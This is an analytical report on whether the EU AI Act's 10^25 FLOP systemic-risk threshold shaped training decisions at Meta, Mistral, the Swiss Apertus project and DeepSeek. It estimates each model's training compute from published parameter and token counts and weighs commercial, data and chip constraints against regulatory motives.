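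The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests, according to *Meta’s superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model*. Leaders of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model, whose weights Meta would not publish. The Times cited two people with knowledge of the matter, according to the technology writer Siegler. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, who may not have known all of Meta's legal thinking, but both gave the same reason for the delay.

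The delay also put Behemoth in a worse legal position. A European release in April or June 2025 would have qualified for the AI Act's two-year grace period, but an autumn release would not. If the Act had been Meta's main worry, it would have hurried the release, or at least released the model outside Europe.

In April, Meta announced that Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several mathematics and science tests. This does not necessarily contradict the reports of poor performance, because Meta was comparing models that do not reason at length before answering, and Patel and colleagues trace part of Behemoth's failure to long reasoning. Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, takes a lot of computing resources in long texts. To save memory, Meta divided the text into fixed blocks, so in most layers the first token of a block had no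 access to what came before. Patel and colleagues think this made it hard for the model to follow an argument from one block to the next, and that Meta lacked the tests to notice the problem in time.

Patel and colleagues also blame the way Meta assigned tokens to the model's experts. In most mixtures of experts, a component called the router picks the best experts for each token. Meta first had the router pick the best tokens for each expert, which spreads the work evenly across experts during training. This works badly when the finished model writes text one token at a time and each expert has few tokens to choose from. Meta changed methods partway through the run, and Patel and colleagues believe the model came out meaningfully worse than if Meta had used the usual method throughout. Meta also switched during the run to data from its own web crawler, which the team struggled to clean.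 Patel and colleagues don't name their sources for most of this, but their account would explain why a company might use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and then not release it.

The small active size of Scout and Maverick has a commercial explanation. Meta wrote that a mixture of experts gives better quality for a fixed amount of training compute and is cheaper to run. Compressed to four bits per parameter, Scout takes up about 55 gigabytes and fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Maverick fits on a single machine with eight H100s. Behemoth would have needed at least 25 to hold its parameters, even at eight bits each. Few developers who download Llama models could have run it, but Meta could use it once to improve models that are far cheaper to run.

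Scout and Maverick were also well below the threshold. A model with 17 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 98 trillion tokens. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion and Maverick, which it called its "product workhorse", on only 22 trillion. Meta could have trained Maverick on more than four times as much data before reaching the threshold, which suggests that the threshold was not what limited these models.

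Behemoth's poor performance is enough to explain why Meta did not release it, and lower running costs explain why Meta made small models from a large one. The EU's duties may have made Meta slightly more willing to give up a disappointing model, but that is not needed to explain any of the evidence, and the duties did not stop Meta from training it.

### Withholding models from Europe

Meta did withhold the two smaller Llama 4 models from European companies. According to the notice Microsoft reproduces, the licence grants no rights to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. A company based in Munich therefore cannot legally download Maverick and build a product on it, but it can use an American company's product built on Maverick, because the restriction exempts end users.

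The policy dates from July 2024, when Meta told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model, but not in the EU, "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" (*Scoop*, 2024). Axios explained that Meta's problem was with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than the AI Act. *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators as it ditches plans to release advanced AI*, in the Irish Examiner, gives the same explanation.

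Meta announced in May 2024 that it would train future models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it sent EU users more than two billion notices offering a way to opt out. In June it had to pause training on European data, and a few weeks later it received dozens of questions from privacy regulators. Meta and other companies signed an open letter complaining that data protection authorities had created "huge uncertainty about what kinds of data can be used", according to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*.

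Meta planned to release the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, where privacy law is nearly the same as the EU's GDPR. A company representative said this was because European regulators took much longer to interpret the law. The UK plan does not show that privacy law was the reason for withholding the model from the EU, because the United Kingdom also lacks the AI Act, and a company worried about that act would have made the same choice.

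Llama 3.1 405B is better evidence. In the same statement, Meta promised to release a larger, text-only Llama 3 model in the EU, and *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* confirms that the Llama 3.1 family was available to EU users. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold compute. The models Meta later withheld from the EU, Scout and Maverick, used less than half the threshold and so were not presumed to pose systemic risk. If Meta had been using its licence to escape the threshold, it would have withheld Llama 3.1 405B and offered Scout and Maverick.

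The licence restriction applies to Llama 4 models of any size because they are multimodal. Meta trained them partly on public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its assistant, so the privacy dispute could well have been the reason for the restriction again, although the notice doesn't include one. The restriction would also be a poor way to avoid the AI Act because it exempts end users, and the Commission counts offering a model inside an application as placing it on the market.

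The restriction may even have disqualified Llama 4 from the AI Act's exception for free and open-source models. The lobbying paper *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* lists Llama 4's licence among those too restrictive to qualify.

Meta's 2024 decision, which Representative Lofgren cited in the debate over SB 1047, shows that a large developer will give up European customers over a legal dispute. But that dispute was about personal data, and a developer can't resolve that kind of dispute by training with less compute.

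### The Code of Practice and the Muse models

Soares still listed Meta as a non-signatory of the EU's Code of Practice in July 2026. Meta's refusal to sign doesn't show that it planned to stay below the threshold. Only the Code's chapter on safety and security is limited to systemic-risk models, and Meta also didn't sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, which apply to smaller models too. Refusing the Code doesn't exempt a company from the Act either, so Meta still has to meet the duties for Llama 3.1 405B from August 2027. Meta had reportedly finished training Behemoth by the time the Commission endorsed the Code.

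Meta has since moved away from releasing its best models openly. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was turning the company towards a model that customers would pay to use. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that some of Meta's largest new models would remain proprietary. Siegler guesses that if the next large model, codenamed Watermelon, is good enough, Meta will keep its weights private and distil a smaller open model from it. That would again leave a large teacher private and a smaller student public, this time because Meta wants to sell access to the better model.

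Muse Spark, the first model from the new laboratory, came out in April 2026. Meta designed it to be small and fast while it developed larger models (Shrivastava, 2026, *'Muse Spark' will power Meta AI assistant on app and web*). Fortune (2026) reports that Meta was using it to test its new architecture and training methods before scaling them up. Meta seems not to have published the model's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether it exceeds the EU threshold. But Meta's plan to scale up suggests that it isn't trying to stay below 10^25. Meta is also building data centres large enough for much bigger models. Patel and colleagues describe one in Ohio that will draw a gigawatt of power and a larger one in Louisiana, where work began at the end of 2024.

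The Muse products have reached Europe slowly. Meta launched Muse, an assistant built on Muse Spark, in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the United Kingdom on 24 November, according to The News' *Mark Zuckerberg brings AI-powered shopping to UK with Muse* (2026). Meta does not appear to have launched it in the EU by then. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reports that Meta first held talks with the British privacy and competition regulators about data protection and the fairness of the app's terms. Similar questions could be delaying an EU launch, as could the AI Act. Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week* reports that Meta brought an earlier assistant to 41 European countries in 2025, about a year late and at first limited to text, after the Irish privacy regulator had asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts.

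Meta's decision to shelve Behemoth after training, its Llama 4 licence, its refusal to sign the Code and the order of the Muse launches all concern release or paperwork. In training, Meta exceeded 10^25 FLOP with Llama 3.1 405B and went further past it with Behemoth, and it made Scout and Maverick small enough to run cheaply. European law did change Meta's training in one documented case, the 2024 pause, but that concerned which posts Meta could train on, not the amount of compute.

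## Mistral and publicly funded European models

Mistral, a Paris company, has more reason than any American developer to stay below 10^25 FLOP. The EU is its home market, so it can't withhold a model there as Meta did, and it has far less money for lawyers and safety testers. The maximum fine can also take a larger share of a small company's turnover, because it is never less than €15 million, which is 15 per cent of a turnover of €100 million. European universities that train models with public money have even less to spend on compliance.

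A cap would also cost these developers little. By the formula used earlier for the American companies, stopping at the threshold would cost a developer about $1 million if it had planned a run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and about $4 million if it had planned 2 × 10^25. A small company could easily spend more than that on its first round of systemic-risk evaluations, security work and reports.

Mistral seems to have crossed the threshold with Large 2 in 2024, probably stayed below it with Large 3 in 2025, and may have crossed it again with Medium 3.5 in 2026. Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, stayed below it, and its computing budget is enough to explain why.

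### What Mistral asked for

While the EU was negotiating the Act in 2023, Mistral argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the general-purpose models underneath them. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position that November and proposed codes of conduct for the developers of such models. Mistral would then have had no compute threshold to avoid. The negotiators instead agreed on binding rules for the models, with the heaviest duties for those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

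Mistral's later requests are milder. In an undated policy paper, *European AI*, Mistral AI asks the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose models, although the Act already contains one. The company may want a higher threshold, or may only want to know how the Commission will apply the existing one. Microsoft, by comparison, explicitly asked for a threshold of 10^26.

The same paper proposes that the EU publish standards and guidelines before new rules apply, accept one standard incident-report form under several laws, and drop duties that a company already meets under another law. These changes would postpone or reduce paperwork, and even a company that expected to stay outside the systemic-risk class would want most of them.

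Mistral also signed the whole Code of Practice, including the chapter on systemic-risk models. It could have left that chapter out if it had decided never to train such a model. But Mistral presents itself as Europe's alternative to American AI, so it might have signed for the sake of its reputation.

### Large 2

Mistral released Large 2 on 24 July 2024, a day after Meta published its paper on Llama 3.1. The legal news service Lexis+ reports that Epoch AI counts Large 2 among the models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, along with OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

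The model's size makes this plausible. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* lists 123 billion parameters, all active, so the model would have reached the threshold after about 13.6 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens that year. Training Large 2 on the same amount of text would have used 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

But Mistral doesn't publish enough for a direct calculation. In such cases Epoch AI uses benchmark results to look for models that score at least as well as the weakest models known to be above 10^25, such as the original GPT-4. An efficient developer could match those scores with less compute, so this method can overestimate a model's training compute. Large 2 could have fallen below the threshold if Mistral had used 12 trillion tokens instead of 15.

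If Epoch is right, Mistral already knew the threshold when it crossed it. Negotiators had agreed on the figure in December 2023, and Mistral probably did most of Large 2's training between then and the model's release the following July. This counts against the idea that the threshold deterred Mistral, though the duties were still a year away at release. Mistral retired Large 2 on 30 March 2025, four months before the duties began, and may never have expected to carry them out for this model.

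### Large 3 and Medium 3.5

Mistral could not count on any such delay for Large 3, which it released on 2 December 2025. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes a mixture of experts with 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion, trained from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. The H200 is an H100 with more memory and the same peak speed, about 10^15 FLOP per second. Both ways of estimating training compute therefore show what the model would have needed to reach the threshold:

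10^25 ÷ (6 × 41 × 10^9) ≈ 41 trillion tokens

10^25 ÷ (3,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

Mistral has not published the number of training tokens or the length of the training run for Large 3. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on their openness, found no paper on the model and no information about its pre-training data.

If Mistral trained for the usual two to four months at 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, its chips would have performed between 3 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the 10^25 threshold. Other developers' figures narrow this a little. With the 22 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 4 Maverick, Large 3 would have taken 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and with the 40 trillion used for Scout, 9.8 × 10^24, both below the threshold. Meta's chips also ran at only about a quarter of their peak speed when training these two mixture-of-experts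 models. At that rate, Mistral's cluster would have needed five months to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is longer than most runs last. Large 3 is therefore probably below the threshold, though a total slightly above it would not be surprising. Mistral also promised a version trained to reason, and that extra training would bring the total closer to the threshold.

So Mistral probably trained one flagship above the threshold before the duties began and the next one below it afterwards, as it would have if it were capping its runs. Commercial reasons could also explain this, much as they could for Llama 4. Large 3 uses a third as many parameters per token as Large 2, which makes it cheaper to train and run. In a compressed format, it fits on a single machine with eight A100s or H100s. Mistral also had only 3,000 chips, few for a flagship, whereas Meta trained Behemoth on about 32,000. Work that Meta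 could do in nine days would have taken Mistral more than three months.

These reasons are sufficient, but Mistral could also have welcomed a training total below 10^25 FLOP. Its next flagship, released in April 2026, helps to separate the explanations. AI-Radar's *Mistral Medium 3.5* describes it as a dense model with 128 billion parameters. Training it takes about three times as much compute per token as training Large 3, so it reaches the threshold after only 13 trillion tokens.

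A company trying to stay below 10^25 FLOP would hardly have gone back to a dense model of that size. Training Medium 3.5 on the 15 trillion tokens that the Swiss universities used for Apertus, a model little more than half as big, would have taken 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, so Mistral would have had to use less text to stay under the threshold. This is the best evidence that Mistral wasn't planning its models around the threshold, though it depends on a minor site's description of the design and a guess about the data. Mistral has been no more open about the Medium models than about Large 3. For Medium 3, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* found no published figures for the data, compute, training time or number of chips.

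Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* lists 31 October 2026 as the model's deprecation date and directs users to its replacement, Large 4. Large 4 reportedly has 49 billion active parameters. If so, its training would reach the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 13.6 trillion | Above, according to Epoch |
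| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 23.8 trillion | Below, at about two-thirds of the threshold |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion | 41 trillion | Probably below |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion | 13 trillion | Unknown, possibly above |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 49 billion (reported) | 34 trillion | Unknown |

### How Mistral classifies its models

Mistral gives each model a legal classification on its website. The page *Mistral Large 3.0* calls Large 3 a "General Purpose AI Model", and *Mistral Medium 3.0* uses the same label for Medium 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5. Neither page adds "with systemic risk", which suggests that Mistral places all four models outside the systemic-risk class.

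This is the closest thing to a statement from the company, but it is ambiguous. Under the Act, models with systemic risk are a kind of general-purpose AI model, so the label would also be correct for a model above the threshold. Mistral may use the same label for all its models.

If Mistral does mean that Medium 3.5 poses no systemic risk, it may have trained the model on fewer than 13 trillion tokens. Alternatively, Mistral could have notified the Commission and persuaded it that the model was not among the most capable. Mistral could make that argument more easily than OpenAI or Google. It says Large 3 entered the LMArena ranking, which is based on users' votes, in sixth place when only open models were counted.

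Mistral lists Medium 3.5 as a version of Medium 3.0, which it released in May 2025, early enough to qualify for the two-year grace period. If the two are legally one model, Mistral might not have to comply for either until August 2027. Whether they count as one model depends on how Mistral trained Medium 3.5, which it hasn't explained.

The documents the Act requires for every general-purpose model are not much help either. *Ministral 3 3B*, an assessment by the Irish research group AIAL, gives Mistral's public summary of the training data for one of its small models about 58 per cent for transparency and notes that the summary does not list the websites Mistral crawled. Mistral publishes these summaries, but with less detail than the Commission's template requires.

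### Apertus

Apertus's developers have published far more than Mistral, enough to show what limited them. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act applies to Apertus because people in the EU can download it. The model missed the Act's grace period by a month.

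The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The first version of the team's own paper, *Apertus* (2025), gives a slightly higher estimate of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Apertus therefore used about two-thirds of the compute threshold for the systemic-risk class.

European law did influence the training, but through its rules on data. *Apertus*, the conference version of the paper (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026), says the team designed its filters to comply with the "data provisions of the EU AI Act" and similar rules. The team checked which websites had opted out of AI training by January 2025, then removed those sites' text from everything collected since 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English data and 4 per cent of the rest.

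Hernández-Cano and colleagues also removed post-training data that lacked a suitable licence. When they tested this filter on the smaller Apertus model, its average score on 13 benchmarks fell from 0.466 to 0.435. They accept this loss for the sake of responsible development. The main text of the paper doesn't mention the threshold. Since they are open about weakening the model to comply with data rules, they would probably have said so if they had also limited its compute for legal reasons.

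They also increased their planned compute during training. They first intended to train on 9 trillion tokens, which would have taken the larger model to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but extended this to 15 trillion. A team worried about the threshold could have kept to the original plan, although even the longer run stayed well below it.

The computing budget left much less room. According to EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS's press release *Apertus* (2025), CSCS contributed over 10 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). That had to cover both Apertus and research into other models for particular fields. The main run of the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million GPU hours, excluding failures and downtime. Including such overheads, the team estimates that a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU hours. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^25 operations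 would take about 13 million.

The institutions might have found the extra computing time. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in a 2026 presentation that Alps, a national research supercomputer, has about 11,000 chips (Schlag, in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*). Training Apertus took more than a third of them for three months, and a run past the threshold would have used the same chips for about four and a half months.

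*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) adds that the centre had to do extra engineering before the machine could support such a long run without constant failures. Limited money, limited machine time and inexperience with runs of this size together explain why Apertus was not trained at a larger scale. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list larger models as future work, as one would expect from a team short of resources.

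The next version could reach the threshold without having more parameters. In the same presentation, Schlag announced that the team was already training Apertus 1.5 by adding "trillions" of tokens to the earlier run. Since the Act counts cumulative compute, another 7 to 9 trillion would take the 70-billion-parameter model past 10^25, and the planned reinforcement learning would count too. The universities would then have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. They would also lose the Article 53 exemption from some documentation duties, which applies only to free and open-source models without systemic risk. If training of Apertus 1.5 stopped just short of 10^25 with machine time left over, that would be much stronger evidence than the first version provides that the threshold had limited training.

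Other public projects have been further from the threshold. The engineering paper names EuroLLM alongside Apertus as a European effort to build open models that respect the AI Act. The largest EuroLLM model in the Apertus team's comparison has 22 billion parameters. It would have to be trained on about 76 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, five times as many as Apertus used, so the threshold can't be why it is small.

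### Computing sites in Europe

Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) sets out plans to expand in Europe, with up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. Mistral is asking large companies to commit to using capacity in Europe for several years, so that it can build more than any one customer would pay for. These plans suggest that the EU's threshold is not pushing Mistral to train elsewhere. OpenAI had warned of a similar effect in California in 2024, when it said SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

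A gigawatt is far more than Mistral would need to train models below the threshold. The Apertus team estimated that its main training run used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, counting only the chips. At that efficiency, reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 7.4 gigawatt-hours, which a gigawatt of chips would use in less than eight hours.

But much of the new capacity is for customers who want to run models, and Mistral hasn't published where it will train its own. It already lets customers choose whether to run models in Europe or the United States. European customers who need to keep their data in the region give Mistral a good reason to build there, whatever it thinks of the AI Act. Moving would not exempt it from the threshold if it kept its European customers. Mistral's plans are therefore good evidence that the Act hasn't driven it away, but they don't show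 that it finds the Act's duties easy to meet.

Mistral worries about European companies leaving. In its policy paper, it claims that a third of the EU's unicorns, start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, have moved their headquarters abroad. It blames 27 separate sets of national rules and a shortage of investment, saying that Europe has 5 per cent of the world's venture capital funds and the United States has 52 per cent. It also complains that overlapping EU digital laws discourage investment, but it doesn't name the compute threshold as a reason to leave.

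Schlag lists "legal necessity" among the reasons for Switzerland to build its own model, Apertus, because the Act requires a degree of transparency about training data that, in his view, existing models cannot provide.

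## DeepSeek V4-Pro: pre-training about 3% below the EU threshold

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China, released the open-weight model V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. By the parameter formula, its pre-training used 97 per cent of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, closer to the threshold than the training compute of any Meta, Mistral or Swiss model with public figures. V4-Pro has no grace period because it came out almost nine months after the EU's duties began. A developer that capped its training to avoid those duties might well reach a similar total.

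But the formula leaves out more compute than the 3 per cent shortfall, so V4-Pro's full training compute was very likely above 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek also trained a much smaller model on almost the same amount of text, which suggests that the amount of available data determined the length of the run.

### The calculation

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company lists 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and 33 trillion training tokens:

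6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Another trillion tokens would have brought the total to about 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek rounded its parameter and token counts, but even the largest values that round to them, 49.5 billion active parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, give 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

DeepSeek's other recent models are much further from the threshold. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gives the figures for V3, and DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives those for V4.1-Flash.

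| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% |

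The V3 compute total can be checked against the chip hours used in training. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that V3 took 2.788 million chip hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China with about the same peak speed. To reach that total, the chips would have had to run at about 33 per cent of their 16-bit peak, which is within the usual range. DeepSeek has not published chip hours for V4-Pro, so its total cannot be checked this way.

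### What the formula leaves out

V4-Pro's pre-training was only 3 × 10^23 operations below the threshold. The formula leaves out attention, but DeepSeek describes the model's design in enough detail for a rough estimate of the operations attention adds.

The model has 128 attention heads that each handle 512 numbers, so relating a token to one stored entry takes about 4 × 128 × 512, or 262,000, operations in each layer. DeepSeek began training on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. Roughly half the layers compress every four tokens into one entry, so the average token can attend to about 512 entries as well as the 128 most recent tokens. Together, these layers take about 5 billion operations per token, while the other layers, which compress the text far more, take just over 1 billion.

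The parameters take 98 billion operations in the same forward pass, so attention adds about 6 per cent. It may have added only 3 per cent if most of the documents were short, because DeepSeek blocked attention between different documents in the same sequence. Attention's share is higher in the later stages, where DeepSeek used sequences of up to a million tokens. Counting attention therefore brings the total roughly to the threshold, and could bring it above. Omitting attention made about as large a difference for Llama 3.1 405B.

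DeepSeek also trained an extra module to predict one token further ahead. The module uses the same configuration as V3's, which adds one layer and a second pass through the output layer. This adds as much computation per token as about 1.8 billion parameters, or nearly 4 per cent of the total. The published layer sizes add up to about 49 billion active parameters without this module, so the formula's result probably excludes it. With attention and the extra module included, pre-training took about 1.04 to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

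Post-training adds to the pre-training total. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, for fields such as mathematics and programming, then distilled them into the final one. Post-training would fill the gap of 3 × 10^23 operations if V4-Pro generated and learned from about 760 billion tokens, at roughly eight operations per active parameter for each token. The final distillation surely counts towards V4-Pro's total, but whether the specialists' training does is a separate legal question. An anonymous online summary, *DeepSeek V4*, puts post-training for the earlier V3.2 at more than 10 per cent of the cost of its pre-training. For V4-Pro, 10 per cent would be 9.7 × 10^23 operations, more than three times the gap.

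The April release was a preview. SemiAnalysis lists a general-release version from 13 August with an added module for generating text faster, so at least some training happened after April.

DeepSeek may have counted training compute differently. In a chart of the computation its models need to run, it counts an 8-bit operation as half an operation and a 4-bit one as a quarter. If it counted training the same way, its figure for V4-Pro could be little more than half the threshold, because much of the training uses 8-bit numbers. But the Act's definition of a floating-point operation, quoted by Pinsent Masons, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" and makes no exception for smaller number formats.

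DeepSeek's report doesn't give total compute, the number of training chips or a figure for post-training, so outsiders can't settle whether V4-Pro passed 10^25. It could have stayed below, but that is unlikely, because attention compute would have to be at the bottom of the estimated range, the extra module would have to be included in the 49 billion active parameters, and post-training would have to be unusually small for DeepSeek.

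### The case for capping

Capping its training compute would have cost DeepSeek very little. A developer that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations and stopped at the threshold would lose about $50,000, by the formula used earlier for the American companies. Even light compliance work would cost more than that, so a company in this position is the most likely to have had a financial reason to cap its training.

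The threshold also matters more to a company that publishes its models' weights. CSIS's *DeepSeek* explains that the systemic-risk duties apply to open-source models too. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence, so if the model crossed the threshold, the company would take on those duties and lose the open-source exemption from documentation duties.

If DeepSeek had capped the run for these reasons, it should have left room for post-training, which it had known since V3.2 could add a tenth or more to the compute. To finish below 10^25 FLOP, it would have had to stop pre-training at about 9 × 10^24, or lower if it wanted a margin for error. Pinsent Masons points to a recital in the Act saying that training takes "considerable planning", including deciding in advance how much compute to use. DeepSeek would therefore have known roughly how much compute the whole project would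 use.

A company that relied on the simple formula and ignored post-training could still have aimed for 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, though this would be a strange mistake for engineers who can describe how much compute each attention layer uses, especially when the cap's only purpose would be to satisfy a regulator. DeepSeek's report does not appear to mention the AI Act, a compute limit or a larger plan that the company cut back.

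### Data and coincidence

The best evidence that DeepSeek didn't cap V4-Pro's compute to stay under the threshold is V4-Flash, which it trained on 32 trillion tokens, only one trillion fewer than V4-Pro. Flash used a quarter of the threshold compute, so DeepSeek could have trained it on about four times as much text before reaching 10^25. DeepSeek describes its corpus as "more than 32T tokens", and the simplest explanation is that it trained both models on about as much good text as it had. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* calls the team relatively vague about what the corpus contains, so outsiders can't easily judge its limits.

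A shortage of data explains the number of tokens but not the size of the model. DeepSeek may have fixed the corpus first and then chosen a size that kept total compute below the threshold. With 33 trillion tokens, a model with 50.5 billion active parameters would have reached 10^25 FLOP, and V4-Pro has 1.5 billion fewer. DeepSeek doesn't explain why it chose 49 billion.

By September, DeepSeek had trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, compared with 33 trillion tokens of text for V4-Pro. Training a model with V4-Pro's active parameters on the larger corpus would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Capping would be a more plausible explanation if DeepSeek had already had 45 trillion usable tokens when it trained V4-Pro, but nothing suggests that it had.

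V4-Pro's total could be this close to the threshold by chance. Suppose that its compute could have fallen anywhere between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance of landing within 3 per cent below 10^25 would be just over 1 per cent. But the compute estimate isn't accurate to 3 per cent, so a range of 10 per cent on either side better reflects the uncertainty, and the chance of landing in that range is about 9 per cent. Anyone who searches dozens of models for the one nearest a threshold should also expect to find one that is very close.

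### Chips and money

DeepSeek's supply of chips probably explains why it did not train V4-Pro with several times more compute. The company's largest pre-training compute grew threefold in the sixteen months from V3 to V4-Pro. At the fourfold yearly growth typical of leading models, it would have reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 55 days, a small cluster by American standards. If it trained V4-Pro as efficiently, the run took about 8.2 million chip hours. That would have taken the V3 cluster more than five months, while about 2,800 H800s could have finished in four.

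The number and type of chips that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro are unknown. The Indian Express article *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models* reports that the V4 models run on Huawei chips, but DeepSeek may have trained them on different ones. The article adds that shipments of Nvidia's H200 had been delayed because China and the United States disagreed over the terms of sale. In its report, DeepSeek says only that it tested, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, one of its methods for dividing work among chips. The newspaper also claims that DeepSeek trained its earlier models on Nvidia H20s, whereas both academic papers name the H800 for V3.

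DeepSeek also doesn't seem to have had idle chips. It describes a scheduler that can interrupt any job on its cluster to run more urgent work. The scheduler is meant to keep the chips busy, and a large company with plenty of hardware might use one too, but DeepSeek's account contains no sign of the unused chips that a cap on training compute might leave.

Money was probably less of a constraint than chips. *LLMs4All* gives an estimated training cost of $5.6 million for V3, or about $2 per chip hour. At that rate, V4-Pro's pre-training would have cost about $16 million. DeepSeek can evidently raise much more than that. It was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai when it released V4.1-Flash, according to NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture*.

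The size of the dataset can explain why the run stopped at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, since DeepSeek had trained Flash on about the same number of tokens. A shortage of chips or money can explain why DeepSeek planned a run near 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, but not why it stopped 3 per cent below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a trillion more tokens, which would have taken the V3 cluster about five days and cost roughly $500,000.

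### Other Chinese open-weight models

Other Chinese developers face similar limits on buying advanced chips. If their training-compute totals were spread widely below 10^25 FLOP, the chip shortage would explain DeepSeek's total better than the law does.

But developers and news reports usually give only a model's total parameter count. The Indian Express lists 1.1 trillion parameters for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and 456 billion for MiniMax's M1. These totals can be a misleading guide to training compute. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, fewer than V3's 671 billion, but took about a third more compute to train because DeepSeek used three times as many tokens.

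The largest Chinese models may already be above the threshold. According to the news report *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (凤凰网, 2026), Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. A 2-trillion-parameter model that activated the same share as V4-Pro would use about 61 billion parameters per token and reach 10^25 FLOP after 27 trillion tokens, fewer than DeepSeek used for either V4 model. The developers may have activated a smaller share or trained on less text, so this doesn't show that any of the three is above the threshold. But if they matched DeepSeek on both, neither the chip shortage nor European law kept them below it.

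### DeepSeek's dealings with European regulators

Capping training compute below the threshold makes sense only for a company that otherwise intends to comply with the Act, and DeepSeek's record is mixed. Press accounts do not name DeepSeek among the signatories of the Code of Practice. They list only some signatories, so DeepSeek could have signed, although a Chinese signatory would surely have attracted attention.

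DeepSeek's English technical documentation for V4 describes it as a "general-purpose AI model", the AI Act's term, and includes headings such as "model dependencies" and "technical means for model integration" (DeepSeek, 2026). This looks like the kind of document the Act requires, so DeepSeek may have written it with European law in mind. But the document doesn't mention the Act, give a figure for training compute or name a representative in the EU.

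The Act requires most non-European providers to appoint such a representative but exempts those whose models are open-source and pose no systemic risk. If DeepSeek thought V4-Pro was below the threshold, it may have concluded that it didn't need one. The lack of a representative could therefore mean either that DeepSeek is ignoring the Act or that it is relying on the exemption.

The documentation gives much less detail about training data. DeepSeek says it used public information from the internet and data licensed from third parties, but it doesn't name any source. Open-source developers still have to publish a summary of their training content, and if this is DeepSeek's only summary, it contains little detail.

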